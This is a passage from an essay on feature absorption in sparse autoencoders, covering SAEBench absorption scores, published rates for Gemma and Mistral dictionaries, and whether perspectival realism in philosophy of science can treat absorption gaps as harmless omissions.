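Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation with a calculation. Chanin worked on this version too, and the original paper had already sketched most of the changes. The new score measures how much each latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe's direction. If latent $i$ fires at strength $a_i$ and has the decoder direction $d_i$, its contribution along the probe direction $p$ is $a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the parent latents, and $A$ the total of all positive contributions from other latents. For a token that the probe classifies correctly, the score is

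$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

if $M$ is smaller than the amount of $p$ in the network's own activation, and 0 otherwise. The score for a letter is the average over these tokens. The table gives three invented tokens whose activations each contain 10 units of the S direction.

| Token | From the parent latents ($M$) | From other latents ($A$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 10.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "silk" | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
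| "stone" | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The average score is 0.44. The older absorption rate would be at most one in three, because the parent latents are inactive only on "stone", and even "stone" would count only if one latent had a clearly larger ablation effect than the others. The new score also counts partial absorption, as on "silk", and doesn't depend on how many latents share the 3 units. Karvonen and colleagues made these changes because they had looked at individual cases and found that, in some dictionaries, most absorption was partial, shared between latents, or both.

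The calculation also works in every layer and doesn't need a prompt that gets the network to perform a task. In principle, researchers could use it for any concept they can train a probe for.

But without ablation, the score can't show that the network uses the contributions that the score adds up. This matters most in the late layers, which the older measure could not reach. By then the network has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt. A high score there means that the parent latents don't account for everything the probe can read at the word, but it doesn't show how the network produces its answer.

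The score can also be above zero without any absorption. Its definition allows a minimum similarity to the probe, a minimum contribution and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published settings switch all three limits off, so every non-parent latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. Suppose the parent latents supply 9.9 of the 10 units, twenty unrelated latents each add 0.1 by chance, and another twenty each subtract 0.1. Small overlaps like these are expected in superposition. They cancel out in the reconstruction, but the score includes only the positive ones and comes to 2/11.9, or 0.17. If the parent latents supplied the full 10 units, the score would be 0.

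Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries with seven methods and found the same trends as the first-letter study. Absorption was lower at higher L0, and it increased with width for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn general and specific latents in nested groups. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents, for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on the same amount of text at every width, so the widest may have been further from fully trained. Although raising L0 reduces absorption, they found that a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, so they suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

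### Rates in public dictionaries

Later papers usually report two numbers from the SAEBench software: the absorption fraction, which is the average score described above, and the full absorption rate, which is closer to the original measure. *AdaptiveK* (2025) proposes a sparse autoencoder whose number of active latents varies by input. It describes the full absorption rate as the share of tokens where the parent latents are inactive and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, supplies nearly all of the letter's direction.

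Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) report the most recent absorption figures for several networks in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. They tested existing public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and a set for the language model Mistral 7B.

| Network | Layers | Absorption fraction | Full absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–8 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| | 9–17 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| | 18–25 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
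| | all | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B | all tested | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Mistral 7B | three layers | 0.429 | 0.415 |

In Gemma 2 2B, about one correctly classified token in thirteen is fully absorbed. The rate is highest from layer 18 onwards, where Chanin and colleagues had expected absorption to continue but could not test for it with ablation. The larger Gemma has a higher absorption fraction but a lower full-absorption rate, so these figures don't show that absorption gets better or worse with network size. The rates for Mistral are about five times as high, but they cover only three layers, and a different researcher trained those dictionaries, so the cause could be the dictionaries rather than the network.

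In the late layers of Gemma 2 2B, the average absorption fraction (0.121) is lower than the full absorption rate (0.137), which should not happen under the published formula. If a token's parent latents are inactive, $M$ is zero and the token scores 1 whenever any other latent contributes. Every fully absorbed token should therefore raise the average fraction by as much as it raises the full rate. The software presumably applied stricter limits to the fraction than the published settings, so it would be unwise to compare these fractions with another paper's without checking the settings.

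Gupte and colleagues mainly tested whether dictionaries still work after the network is compressed by pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero. They removed half the weights with three different methods and left the dictionaries unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, the average full absorption rate stayed between 0.068 and 0.078, close to the original 0.075, although the crudest method, which removes the smallest weights, raised the rate in the first 18 layers and lowered it in the rest. The same method reduced another SAEBench score, which measures whether zeroing a concept's latents affects only that concept, from 0.045 to 0.013. Average absorption changed much less, perhaps because gaps depend largely on the dictionary's own weights, which pruning did not alter.

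Training a new dictionary on a pruned network can have a much larger effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the original dictionary with a new one for layer 12 of a pruned Gemma 2 2B. For the activations that pass from one layer to the next, the absorption fraction rose from 0.106 to 0.355 with the new dictionary, while the full absorption rate fell from 0.102 to 0.001. The new dictionary therefore shows more absorption by the first score and less by the second. It also split each letter across more parent latents, 2.4 on average compared with 1.2. Many latents in the new dictionary seem to have shared the letter information, with a single latent hardly ever carrying all of it for a word.

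Their results also show that absorption varies widely between letters. In the original dictionary, the full absorption rate had a mean and a standard deviation of 0.102 across letters, so many letters could have almost no absorption while a few have a great deal. The direction of the scale also differs between papers. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score, so higher is better, while the tables in both pruning papers give the score itself, so higher means more absorption.

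All of these networks date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. The test does not work on networks too small to spell reliably. The SAEBench software includes a warning that its absorption results are reliable only from about 2 billion parameters, and Gupte, Zhang and Khalili left out Pythia 70M for this reason. Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B are also below that limit. The original measure is less vulnerable to this problem, because a token counts only if the probe finds the right letter and ablating the absorbing latent affects the answer.

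### Beyond spelling

The argument from the toy model applies to any parent and child. Karvonen and colleagues would expect absorption in pairs such as pigs and mammals, India and Asia, and red and colour, but they test only first letters. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because the word "short" always starts with S, and the toy experiments produced milder absorption when the child sometimes appeared without its parent. The rate for deception or bias therefore can't be inferred from the 7% rate for letters.

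*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the projection-based scores to families of related concepts in GPT-2. That network has fewer than 2 billion parameters, and there is no ablation to show that it uses what the other latents contribute. Zhang also studies families of concepts, but uses "absorption" to mean the loss of the specific latents, which is almost the opposite of a gap in the general one. So the evidence that combines a parent latent failing to fire with an effect on the network's output still comes from experiments on first letters.

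Extending that evidence to other concepts takes more than finding more labelled words. Every pig is a mammal, but a network processing a sentence about the price of pigs may not need that fact and may not represent it. If it doesn't, a "mammal" latent that stays inactive is not an error. In the spelling task, the network outputs the first letter when prompted for it, so researchers know that the information was available.

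## What perspectival realism allows and what it must rule out

A latent's failure to activate isn't always an error, since a description can leave things out and still be true. Philosophers of science face a similar problem with scientific models. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid to explain how waves travel, and as a collection of separate particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it. Both models work, but water can't be both continuous and made of separate particles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* calls this the problem of inconsistent models. Realists, who think that successful science describes the world as it is, have to explain how so many successful models can contradict each other, and perspectival realism is one attempt to do so.

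Perspectival realists hold that the world doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but that people learn about it only from some vantage point, which includes their instruments, models and methods. They also hold that more than one vantage point can be legitimate. A traditional realist can agree with much of this. For example, both can accept that every telescope has limits and that the sky doesn't change when an astronomer switches telescopes. They disagree about whether science can get from such limited views to facts that hold regardless of vantage point.

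### Colour vision and instruments

Ronald Giere, the philosopher who did most to develop the view, started from colour vision in his book *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). The human eye responds only to a narrow band of electromagnetic radiation, and the colour a person sees depends on the surface, the light and the eye. Someone with red–green colour blindness sees fewer colours in a bowl of fruit than most people, but it would be odd to call either view of the fruit mistaken. The colour-blind person would be mistaken only if they concluded that a red apple and a green one reflect the same light.

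Giere argues that scientific instruments are similar. They respond only to some inputs, and their output partly reflects how they work. Massimi (2012) discusses two of his examples in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*. Astronomers have an image of the Trifid Nebula as produced by a particular three-colour photographic process, not an image of the nebula in itself. Doctors likewise have an image of the brain as produced by a CT or fMRI scanner. According to Metapsychology's review of Giere's book *Scientific Perspectivism*, he accepts that when different telescopes detect an object, this indicates that something is there (philosophers call such agreement robustness). But he insists that detecting it from several perspectives is different from detecting it from no perspective.

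Giere extends the argument to models and theories, and finally to truth. Massimi (2017), in *Perspectivism*, quotes his statement that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". Giere denies that this makes the facts a matter of opinion. Massimi illustrates Giere's reply with an experiment by the Renaissance architect Brunelleschi, who painted the Baptistery in Florence and made a hole in the painting. Standing where he had painted it, Brunelleschi looked through the hole and found that the painting's reflection in a mirror matched the real building. The Baptistery is there wherever anyone stands, and a careless painting would not have matched it.

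So Giere's view does allow for error. A claim is false when the data don't fit the model, and people can also go wrong by trusting an unreliable instrument. But both the data and the model belong to the perspective, so a mistake that the perspective itself produces is hard to catch. Suppose someone takes a single dictionary's firings as the only data. The latent labeled "starts with S" then defines which words count as starting with S, and because it doesn't fire on "short", "short" isn't one of them. The misfit appears only when a probe or an ablation experiment provides other data, and Giere has no notion of truth across perspectives that could settle which perspective is right. He could reply that the dictionary, the probe and the ablation all belong to one broad research perspective. But then the dictionary is only part of a perspective, and calling its gaps "perspectival" doesn't excuse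 them.

### Truth and justification

Massimi worries that Giere's account of truth is closer to relativism than to realism. Her own perspectival realism keeps three commitments of ordinary realism: the world is independent of minds and perspectives, scientists mean their claims literally, and a true claim corresponds to the facts. In her view, people's perspectives affect how they come to know that a claim is true and what justifies their believing it.

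Her main example in the 2012 paper is the physicist J. J. Thomson. In 1897, he concluded from his experiments that cathode rays, the beams that cross a glass vacuum tube, consisted of negatively charged particles. He called them corpuscles and denied that they were electrons, because he understood electrons to be structures in the ether, a medium that physicists thought filled all space. Massimi argues that his methods were reliable and the belief fitted well with his other beliefs, so in one sense it was justified from his perspective. But the idea of electrons as parts of the ether came from a speculative theory of the atom, and anyone who looked into its origins would find the belief less well supported, even though the composition of cathode rays had not changed.

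Whether a claim's truth depends on perspective is a separate question from whether people's reasons for believing it do. "The apple is to the left of the bowl" is true from one side of a table and false from the other. The truth of "The apple weighs 150 grams" doesn't depend on where you stand, although people with different scales may have different reasons to believe it. *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (Massimi, 2016) compares several ways of understanding truth in perspectival terms and rejects those that make it relative to a perspective. Scientific claims are more like the one about the apple's weight. To count as perspectivally true, they have to correspond to the world and also meet the standards of the perspective in which scientists make them.

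She calls these standards of performance-adequacy. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* gives as examples accuracy in relation to fundamental equations, testability, and fruitfulness across a variety of practices. Meeting them is necessary but not sufficient, because if it were sufficient, every community could certify its own claims. Massimi therefore gives perspectives a second role. Scientists with a different perspective can check whether an older claim still meets the standards its original supporters set for it.

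Ancient Greek astronomers, for example, explained the motion of the planets with crystalline spheres. They expected the theory to account for stable circular orbits and to agree with astronomical data. By Newton's time, it had failed on both counts, since the orbits turned out to be ellipses and the old astronomical tables gave the wrong date for Easter. Later astronomers found the error by applying the Greeks' own standards with better data. Massimi concludes that the theory was never true, even from the Greek perspective, because there are no such spheres in nature.

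The paper on nerve signals interprets Massimi as allowing that a claim may be true in one perspective and false in another. This is hard to reconcile with what she writes about viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Fluid dynamics treats the viscosity of water as a basic property. Statistical mechanics describes water as a large number of molecules. No single molecule is viscous, but physicists can derive the viscosity from the molecules' average motion. Statistical mechanics therefore explains the property that fluid dynamics takes as basic, and a claim about water's viscosity that is true in one isn't false in the other.

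### Can we restate perspectival facts as plain ones?

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, argues that the modest form of perspectivism is uncontroversial and the stronger form is unsupported. He defines a perspectival fact as a claim that is true only relative to a perspective. The stronger form is that scientists can know only perspectival facts, either because non-perspectival facts are out of reach or because there aren't any.

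The limited range of instruments does not support the strong form, because a description can be incomplete and still true. Chakravartty quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton on this point: "Completeness and objectivity are orthogonal." Someone can correctly describe the front of a house without describing the back. Similarly, a detector that responds only to charge and motion can still show that charged bodies exert forces on one another, which is true from every perspective.

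Instruments also contribute something of their own, and this is harder to dismiss. A scanning tunnelling microscope, for instance, blurs any detail smaller than about 0.1 nanometres across, so its pictures aren't simply like the surfaces. Chakravartty responds by restating such results as facts about how a thing behaves under given conditions. Salt dissolves in water, but not if the water is already saturated. It has a disposition to dissolve that shows itself only in some conditions, whoever investigates it, so nobody concludes that its solubility depends on perspective. Light likewise has a disposition to produce wave-like effects in certain detectors. Once the claims include the conditions, they are no longer perspectival, and those that looked incompatible can all be true.

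Massimi accepts that the facts may be perspective-independent, but asks how anyone knows which dispositions a thing has. Suppose a physicist assumes that an electrometer's reading of a charge is correct, and so concludes that the meter was accurate this time. After many repetitions, the physicist concludes that the meter is reliable in general, although the only evidence is the meter's own readings. Epistemologists call this circular support bootstrapping. In practice, physicists check the wiring, calibrate the meter, and rely on other beliefs about magnetic fields, their equipment and their own eyesight. For Massimi, knowledge depends on a perspective in the sense that a belief is justified only if it fits into this wider body of beliefs.

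The label of a latent can gain support in the same circular way. Someone who chose "starts with S" after reading the examples on which the latent fires most strongly may confirm the label by reading more examples on which it fires. None of these checks could reveal that the latent does not fire on "short".

The reply concedes much of what would make perspectival realism a distinctive philosophical view. If the facts are the same for everyone and only justification depends on a perspective, many traditional realists could agree. Massimi credits Chakravartty with the point that a dispositional realist might also accept the wider body of beliefs. She answers that such a realist has already moved a long way towards her position. By then the two sides mostly agree about the facts, and their dispute is partly about what to call the resulting view.

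The restatement also can't separate perspectives from distortions, because it works for bad results as well as good ones. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees has a disposition to show 20 degrees in boiling water. This is true from every perspective, but useless to someone who wants to know how hot the water is. Similarly, it is a fact that training one particular autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B produced a latent that fires on many S-words but not on "short", and it would still be a fact if the gap were an artifact. Chakravartty could answer that this fact concerns the network and the training procedure together, while the person who labels the latent wants to know about the network. This is right, but we still have to work out which parts of the result come from the network.

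### Dictionaries as vantage points

None of these philosophers discusses sparse autoencoders, and no published work appears to apply perspectival realism to absorption, so the argument from here on is a reconstruction.

The target is the set of activations that a network produces at a given layer when it reads text. Unlike planets, these activations depend on human activity, because people built the network. But they don't depend on any dictionary, since training a second one on the same layer doesn't change them. The vantage point consists of the dictionary's width, sparsity level and training data. A feature that rarely occurs in the training data may not get a latent. A dictionary trained only on English prose would probably be of little use for Korean or computer code, but nobody would call it false for that reason.

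The comparison is looser in other respects. For Massimi, a scientific perspective belongs to a community in a particular period or culture, with its own instruments, models and standards. The same few research groups train dictionaries of different widths, using much the same methods. These dictionaries are closer to Giere's instruments, or to the rival models that scientists use within a single period. Massimi treats the use of such rival models as a separate, "synchronic" version of perspectival realism, whose main problem is whether the models describe the same thing.

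The philosopher Margaret Morrison, whose objection Massimi discusses, points out that nuclear physics has about thirty inconsistent models of the nucleus. These models don't answer basic questions about the nuclear force, either singly or together. Morrison thinks calling them perspectives doesn't help, because physicists would still lack a consistent account of what the nucleus is like. On Massimi's reading of the objection, perspectivism then becomes a form of instrumentalism, which treats models as useful tools rather than descriptions. The same could happen with a collection of dictionaries. Each might be good for some purpose, such as finding latents that change the network's behaviour, without giving us any reason to think they all describe one set of features.

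### Leaving something out and reporting something false

Whether a gap in a dictionary is an omission or a falsehood depends on the claim someone uses the dictionary to make. For example, some dictionaries have no latent for a particular first letter. Someone who inspected one would learn nothing about that letter, but wouldn't be misled unless they assumed the dictionary covered everything.

The latent for S is more like a map that shows footpaths but omits one. A walker who looks at the empty space will conclude that there is no path. If the legend restricts the map to paths longer than a kilometre, the empty space means only that there is no long path, so the reader needs the legend to interpret it.

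The latent's inactivity on "short" could mean that it provides no information about the word's first letter, in which case it is incomplete but not false, or that the word doesn't start with S, which is false. Perspectival realists might prefer the first reading because it makes every gap a harmless omission, but they would have to apply it consistently. The Gemma dictionary has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so more than 99% of its latents are inactive on an average token. If inactivity never carried information, nobody could use the dictionary to conclude that a feature is absent, and a deception latent couldn't help show that an answer is honest. People who use latents as detectors rely on the second reading.

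Another defence is to change the rule so that it excludes the missing case. A mapmaker who is told that a path is missing could add "except the path by the mill" to the legend. The map would then be accurate, but only because the mapmaker wrote the mistake into the rule, and any map could be made accurate this way. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" is the same kind of rule, at least until someone finds a general reason for the exception. A rule for what a dictionary covers therefore has to be available before anyone examines the gaps, and it has to predict something about words that nobody has checked yet.

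A perspective can even contain falsehoods, as long as people know how to allow for them. Chakravartty distinguishes abstraction, which leaves features out, from idealisation, which represents them in a distorted way. His example is the map of the world. The Mercator projection approximates the shapes of land masses well but gets their relative sizes wrong, and the Peters projection does the reverse. Learning to read such a map partly means learning which deviations to ignore. On a Mercator map, the scale at latitude $\varphi$ is $1/\cos\varphi$ times the scale at the equator, so at 60 degrees north the map doubles lengths and quadruples areas relative to the equator. A reader who knows the formula can recover the true size of any small region.

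Sparse autoencoders have at least one distortion of this kind. In the example of a single latent with an L1 penalty, the latent's activation is too low by $\lambda/2$. Anyone who knows $\lambda$ can add $\lambda/2$ back, so the error needn't mislead anyone. Absorption would be equally harmless if researchers had a comparable formula for where a latent will fail to activate and how much of its feature another latent has taken over.

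### The demands on a dictionary

If we put these points together, a dictionary has to meet six demands to count as a perspective on a network.

1. The claims that people base on the dictionary are about the network's activations. What the network represents makes them true or false, and a person's choice of label or training method does not.
2. People can state which features and inputs the dictionary covers, and what a silent latent means, without first looking up the gaps.
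3. Within that coverage, the claims are true. If people take silence to mean absence, the feature has to be absent when its latent is silent as well as present when it fires.
4. Where the training method distorts the result, people know how it does so and can correct for it. Otherwise they can't separate what comes from the network from what comes from the method, which is the usual worry about artifacts.
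5. The claims hold up when researchers check them with something other than the dictionary and its training loss, such as a probe or an ablation experiment.
6. The claims are compatible with the true claims that people base on other dictionaries for the same activations, once they state the width, sparsity level and training data of each. Differences in detail are acceptable, but contradictions are not.

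The first demand is the realist part of the view, and Massimi and Chakravartty would both accept it. Giere might resist it if it meant a claim could be true independently of every perspective. But he could still accept that a network's activations don't change with the dictionary used to describe them.

The fifth demand comes from Massimi's requirement that perspectives can't certify their own claims. The training loss can't serve as an independent check, because in the toy model with a strict hierarchy, full absorption gave the lowest loss. But researchers also want each latent to stand for one concept, and that standard isn't part of the loss. A dictionary can therefore fail by a standard its own supporters accept, as the crystalline spheres did. A probe also depends on a perspective, since someone has to choose its labels and it may read out information that the network never uses. But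 its mistakes have different causes from the dictionary's, so it can reveal a gap that the dictionary's own firings can't.

None of the six demands requires a dictionary to be complete or to be the only correct one. They also don't require its features to be natural properties, the divisions that some philosophers believe exist in the world regardless of human interests. A narrow dictionary with one latent for base64 and a wide dictionary with many could both meet all six.

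Taken literally, though, the third demand would rule out every existing dictionary and most measuring instruments. Latents sometimes fire by mistake, probes misclassify words, and thermometers are a little off. A perspectival realist should tolerate a small amount of random error if people know roughly how large it is. Even a rare systematic error is harder to excuse, because repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it. If a latent with a 5% error rate misses a different 5% of words in each context, someone who looks at several contexts will probably detect the feature in one of them. If it misses the same 5% every time, looking at more contexts won't help a person who cares about those words.

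## Whether absorption differs in kind from feature splitting

A dictionary can divide words that share a first letter among several latents without misleading anyone. In a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L", such as "LIFT" and "LF-Net". They don't think this splitting is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and whether one or two is more useful may depend on the task. They object to absorption because its exceptions look arbitrary. Someone who knows that latent 7112 covers lower-case "l" can predict what it will do on a new word, but nobody could have predicted from other S-words that latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, would miss "short".

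Yet they also call absorption a "problematic variant of feature-splitting", which creates a difficulty for perspectival realists, who would presumably accept a dictionary with two L latents as one more partial view of the network. If absorption is a form of splitting, it isn't obvious why perspectival realists should treat a dictionary with gaps any differently.

### The threshold for a split

Chanin and colleagues count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises a probe's F1 by more than 0.03, the same rule they use to decide which latents count as parents in the absorption rate. They rank the latents by their weights in a probe trained on the whole dictionary, then add as many as 15 in that order. F1 jumped when they added the second latent for the letter L, but hardly changed for N. Splits like L's raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Both absorption and splits, by this measure, were more common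 in dictionaries with a lower L0.

Suppose the latents found so far make no false detections and cover 80% of the words with a given letter. Their F1 is 2 × 0.8/1.8, or 0.889. To raise F1 by the required 0.03, to 0.919, recall has to reach 85%, so a further latent counts as part of the split only if it covers more than about 5% of the letter's words. If it covers 4%, the researchers may classify its words as absorbed instead, although nothing about how the dictionary represents these words changes at 5%.

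The percentage also depends on whether each word is counted once or every time it appears. The test uses tokens from the model's vocabulary, where "the" is one T-word among many, but in ordinary English text "the" makes up a large share of T-words. If a latent for "the" fired in place of the T latent, it could look like absorption in a vocabulary list and like a split in running text.

Still, a somewhat arbitrary threshold can help to detect a real difference. Doctors use a cut-off of about 38°C to identify fever, which helps them detect infection, although an infected patient differs from a healthy one in more than temperature. If splitting and absorption differ in kind, the difference must likewise lie in something other than the number of words a latent covers.

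### Why a parent and child cannot both survive

Dorrell uses the loss to ask which latents could coexist in a dictionary if training had worked perfectly. His analysis uses an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1. It leaves out the encoder, so the latents can take whatever non-negative strengths give the lowest loss. A dictionary is locally optimal if no small change would lower the loss, and this requirement restricts how any two of its latents can be related.

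For two latents A and B, whose decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$, the main restriction is

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest strength of B while A is silent}}{\text{average strength of B over all inputs}}.$$

If the directions are at right angles, the left side is 1, so B must reach at least its average strength on some input where A is inactive. Two unrelated features easily meet this condition because each is often present without the other.

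With more than two latents, the restriction uses a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points. Each point records how strongly the other latents fire, relative to their averages, on one input where A does not fire. The angles between A's direction and the others' directions determine another point, which must lie inside this hull.

Dorrell's example of a hierarchy is "dog" and "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so a labrador latent that works properly never fires when the dog latent is inactive. The right side of the inequality is therefore 0, and the condition fails unless $\cos\theta = 1$, in which case the two latents have the same direction and no longer distinguish labradors from other dogs. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a clean parent latent and a clean child latent, whatever the angle between them.

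The reason is that a small change always lowers the loss. The dog latent can fire slightly less on labradors while the labrador latent's direction tilts towards "dog" to compensate, as in the series of dictionaries indexed by $\delta$. This is possible because the dog latent is active on every labrador, so its activation can be reduced. If the labrador latent sometimes fired without the dog latent, the same change would push the dog latent below zero on those inputs. To prevent that, the dictionary would have to raise the dog latent by a constant on every input, which adds to the L1 penalty.

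In ordinary splitting, a dictionary can avoid the problem by having a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, so that only one of them fires on any given dog. Dorrell shows that latents that never fire together are stable when their directions are at right angles, as long as some inputs activate none of them. Alternatively, the dictionary can keep the dog latent but turn it off on labradors. The dog and labrador latents then never fire together, and the dog latent covers only the breeds that have no latent of their own. Dorrell concludes that absorption is splitting in which one category is "none of the other specific ones".

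### A test on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the condition on an existing L1 dictionary with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He ran the dictionary on about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the web-page dataset used to train it. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations. A partial search through sets of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

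The same dictionary did produce violations on activations it wasn't trained for. There were 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced some. For example, one latent normally responds to foreign words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that a latent for words like "as" never fired without it, though in English the latents for such grammatical words fired almost entirely on their own. So whether one latent is the parent of another can depend on the text.

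These failures show that the condition isn't trivial, but it is easier to pass than one might expect from 14 million pairs. Suppose a child latent fires at a constant strength on 1% of the tokens, or about 650. Its strength when it fires is then 100 times its average, whereas the condition never requires more than twice the average. If the parent latent is silent on even one of those 650 tokens, the pair passes. The test therefore rules out strict hierarchies between latents but not nearly strict ones. Most latents for a single word like "short" would probably also fire too rarely to be included.

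We can't tell from a pass whether the dictionary contains full splits or gaps, because both satisfy the condition. Dorrell also points out that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. The support for the unification is therefore mainly mathematical, and the GPT-2 result is consistent with it.

### Three dictionaries for the letter S

The table uses invented counts to illustrate the leftover category. It shows how three dictionaries for the same layer might divide a sample of 100 words that start with S.

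| Words | Count | One general latent | Full split | General latent with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words | 25 | S | capital S | S |
| "said" | 9 | S | lower-case s | "said" |
| "short" | 5 | S | lower-case s | "short" |
| Other lower-case words | 61 | S | lower-case s | S |

In each dictionary, exactly one of the listed latents fires on each word. The full split divides the 100 words into groups of 75 and 25, and the dictionary with gaps divides them into groups of 86, 9 and 5. For splitting, *A Geometric View* requires only that the narrower latents together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad one, with roughly no overlap. Both dictionaries meet this definition, since it doesn't require that anyone can describe the groups.

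Now suppose a wider dictionary has a latent for "small", which accounts for 4 of the 61 other words. If the new latent absorbs the first letter too, the S latent in the dictionary with gaps fires on 82 words instead of 86. Its accurate label, "starts with S, except for 'said' and 'short'", now needs a third exception, even though the network and the words haven't changed. Another training run might have produced latents for "said" and "seven", in which case the S latent would have fired on "short". We therefore can't say what the S latent stands for until we know which S words have their own latents.

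This can also happen to the full split. A latent for "small" could take 4 words from the lower-case latent, leaving it with 71. Real splits may well have such gaps, and the absorption rate allows for them by counting only words that every latent in a split misses. Splitting and absorption can therefore occur together in one dictionary.

A defender of the leftover latent could argue that it follows a general rule, firing on S-words that have no latent of their own. This rule is better than a list of exceptions because it predicts how the latent will behave on words nobody has checked. Leftover categories can also be legitimate. Traditional biology, for instance, excludes birds from the reptiles, although crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, and people who know about the exception rarely have trouble with the word "reptile".

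But every textbook that uses the traditional category makes the same exception for birds, whereas the exceptions to the S latent vary with the dictionary. The rule is also hard to apply, because someone would have to search thousands of latents for one that responds to the word and carries enough of the S direction, which is easy to miss in a latent like 1085. The rule itself would need checking too, since the general latent may still fire on some words that have their own. And "has no latent of its own" describes the dictionary, when readers of the label want to know about the network.

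### How far splitting can go

Such latents can also arise without hierarchies. Dorrell credits Demian Till with a 2024 argument that a dictionary with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves. The argument requires only that two features often occur together, not that one implies the other.

A dictionary with three latents can represent three orthogonal features, two common and one rare, with one latent each. It could instead use one latent for each common feature on its own, a third for the two together, and none for the rare feature. When both common features are present at strength 1, separate latents need a total strength of about 2, while the combined latent needs only about 1.41. But the dictionary with the combined latent misses the rare feature whenever it occurs. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, it still has the lower loss if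 the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature. In the toy experiment with independent features, $\lambda$ was so small that giving up a feature would not have lowered the loss.

Adding a fourth latent lets the dictionary represent the rare feature, but it doesn't remove the combination. A wider dictionary can also learn more combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions. Some of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in particular branches of mathematics may have arisen this way. The network could have separate features for "the" and for algebra, and none for "the" in algebra, but the dictionary might still learn a latent for the pair.

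Dorrell takes this process to the limit of unlimited width, where one latent per data point gives the lowest possible loss. This is because, if two latents with different directions fire on the same input, a single latent pointing along their sum could give the same reconstruction with less total strength. Fewer than one latent per data point are enough if several activations lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset, because one latent can represent all of them at different strengths. In a toy dataset shaped like a cross, only 4 of 30 latents ever fired, one for each arm. Activations close enough to the offset need no latent.

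Activations in a language model probably don't line up so neatly, so there may be no natural point where splitting stops. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would list an idealised set of features. On Dorrell's analysis, it would be closer to a list of its training data. Real dictionaries are much narrower, and their encoders also limit how finely they can split, since a latent aimed at one activation would tend to fire on similar ones.

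As more words get their own latents, the S latent covers fewer words, and in the limit it disappears. Absorption is then an intermediate stage of feature splitting.

### From splitting to perspectives

The case for treating absorption as harmless can be set out in three steps:

1. Splitting produces different perspectives on one network.
2. Absorption is a form of splitting.
3. So absorption produces different perspectives on one network.

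One way to resist the second step is to compare decoder directions. Suvorikova and colleagues give simplified models of both splitting and absorption. When a latent splits in their model, the new latents divide up its inputs but all keep its direction. In their model of absorption, the absorbing latent has a new direction that mixes the general feature with the specific one. If real dictionaries worked like this, splitting and absorption would clearly differ in kind, in a way that Dorrell's comparison of firing patterns leaves out.

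But a split of this pure type doesn't lower the training loss, because two latents that have the same direction and never fire together give the same reconstruction and L1 penalty as one latent. A split lowers the loss only if the new directions fit their own inputs better. In a full split by breed, a labrador latent has to represent both what labradors share with other dogs and what sets them apart, just as an absorbing latent does.

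In the absorption model of Suvorikova and colleagues, splitting and absorption lie on one scale. If the general feature is $c$ times as strong as the specific one, the absorbing latent's cosine similarity with the general feature is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. At $c = 3$ this is 0.95, so the latent looks like a slightly specialised version of the general one, as in a recognisable split. At $c = 0.12$ it is 0.12, which is the cosine similarity between latent 1085 and the S probe. The latent's direction affects how easily someone could find it, but there is no obvious point on the scale where splitting becomes absorption.

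*Tree SAE* instead defines splitting as when the dictionary has specialised latents but never learns the general concept, and absorption as when a general latent develops "blind spots". This distinction works for clear examples, but a latent that fires on 86 of 100 S-words can lose them a few at a time until it covers only three, and we can't identify the word at which it stops being general. The second step of the argument therefore looks sound, at least if "splitting" means any division of a general latent's inputs among narrower latents.

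If absorption and splitting are the same in kind, though, someone could argue that splitting must be a distortion because absorption is one. Dorrell's own analysis gives this some support, since he attributes both to the dictionary-learning objective. He denies that splitting is good evidence that networks lack hierarchies, because the method would split any hierarchy the network had. Jin and colleagues likewise trace both to penalties computed separately for each input.

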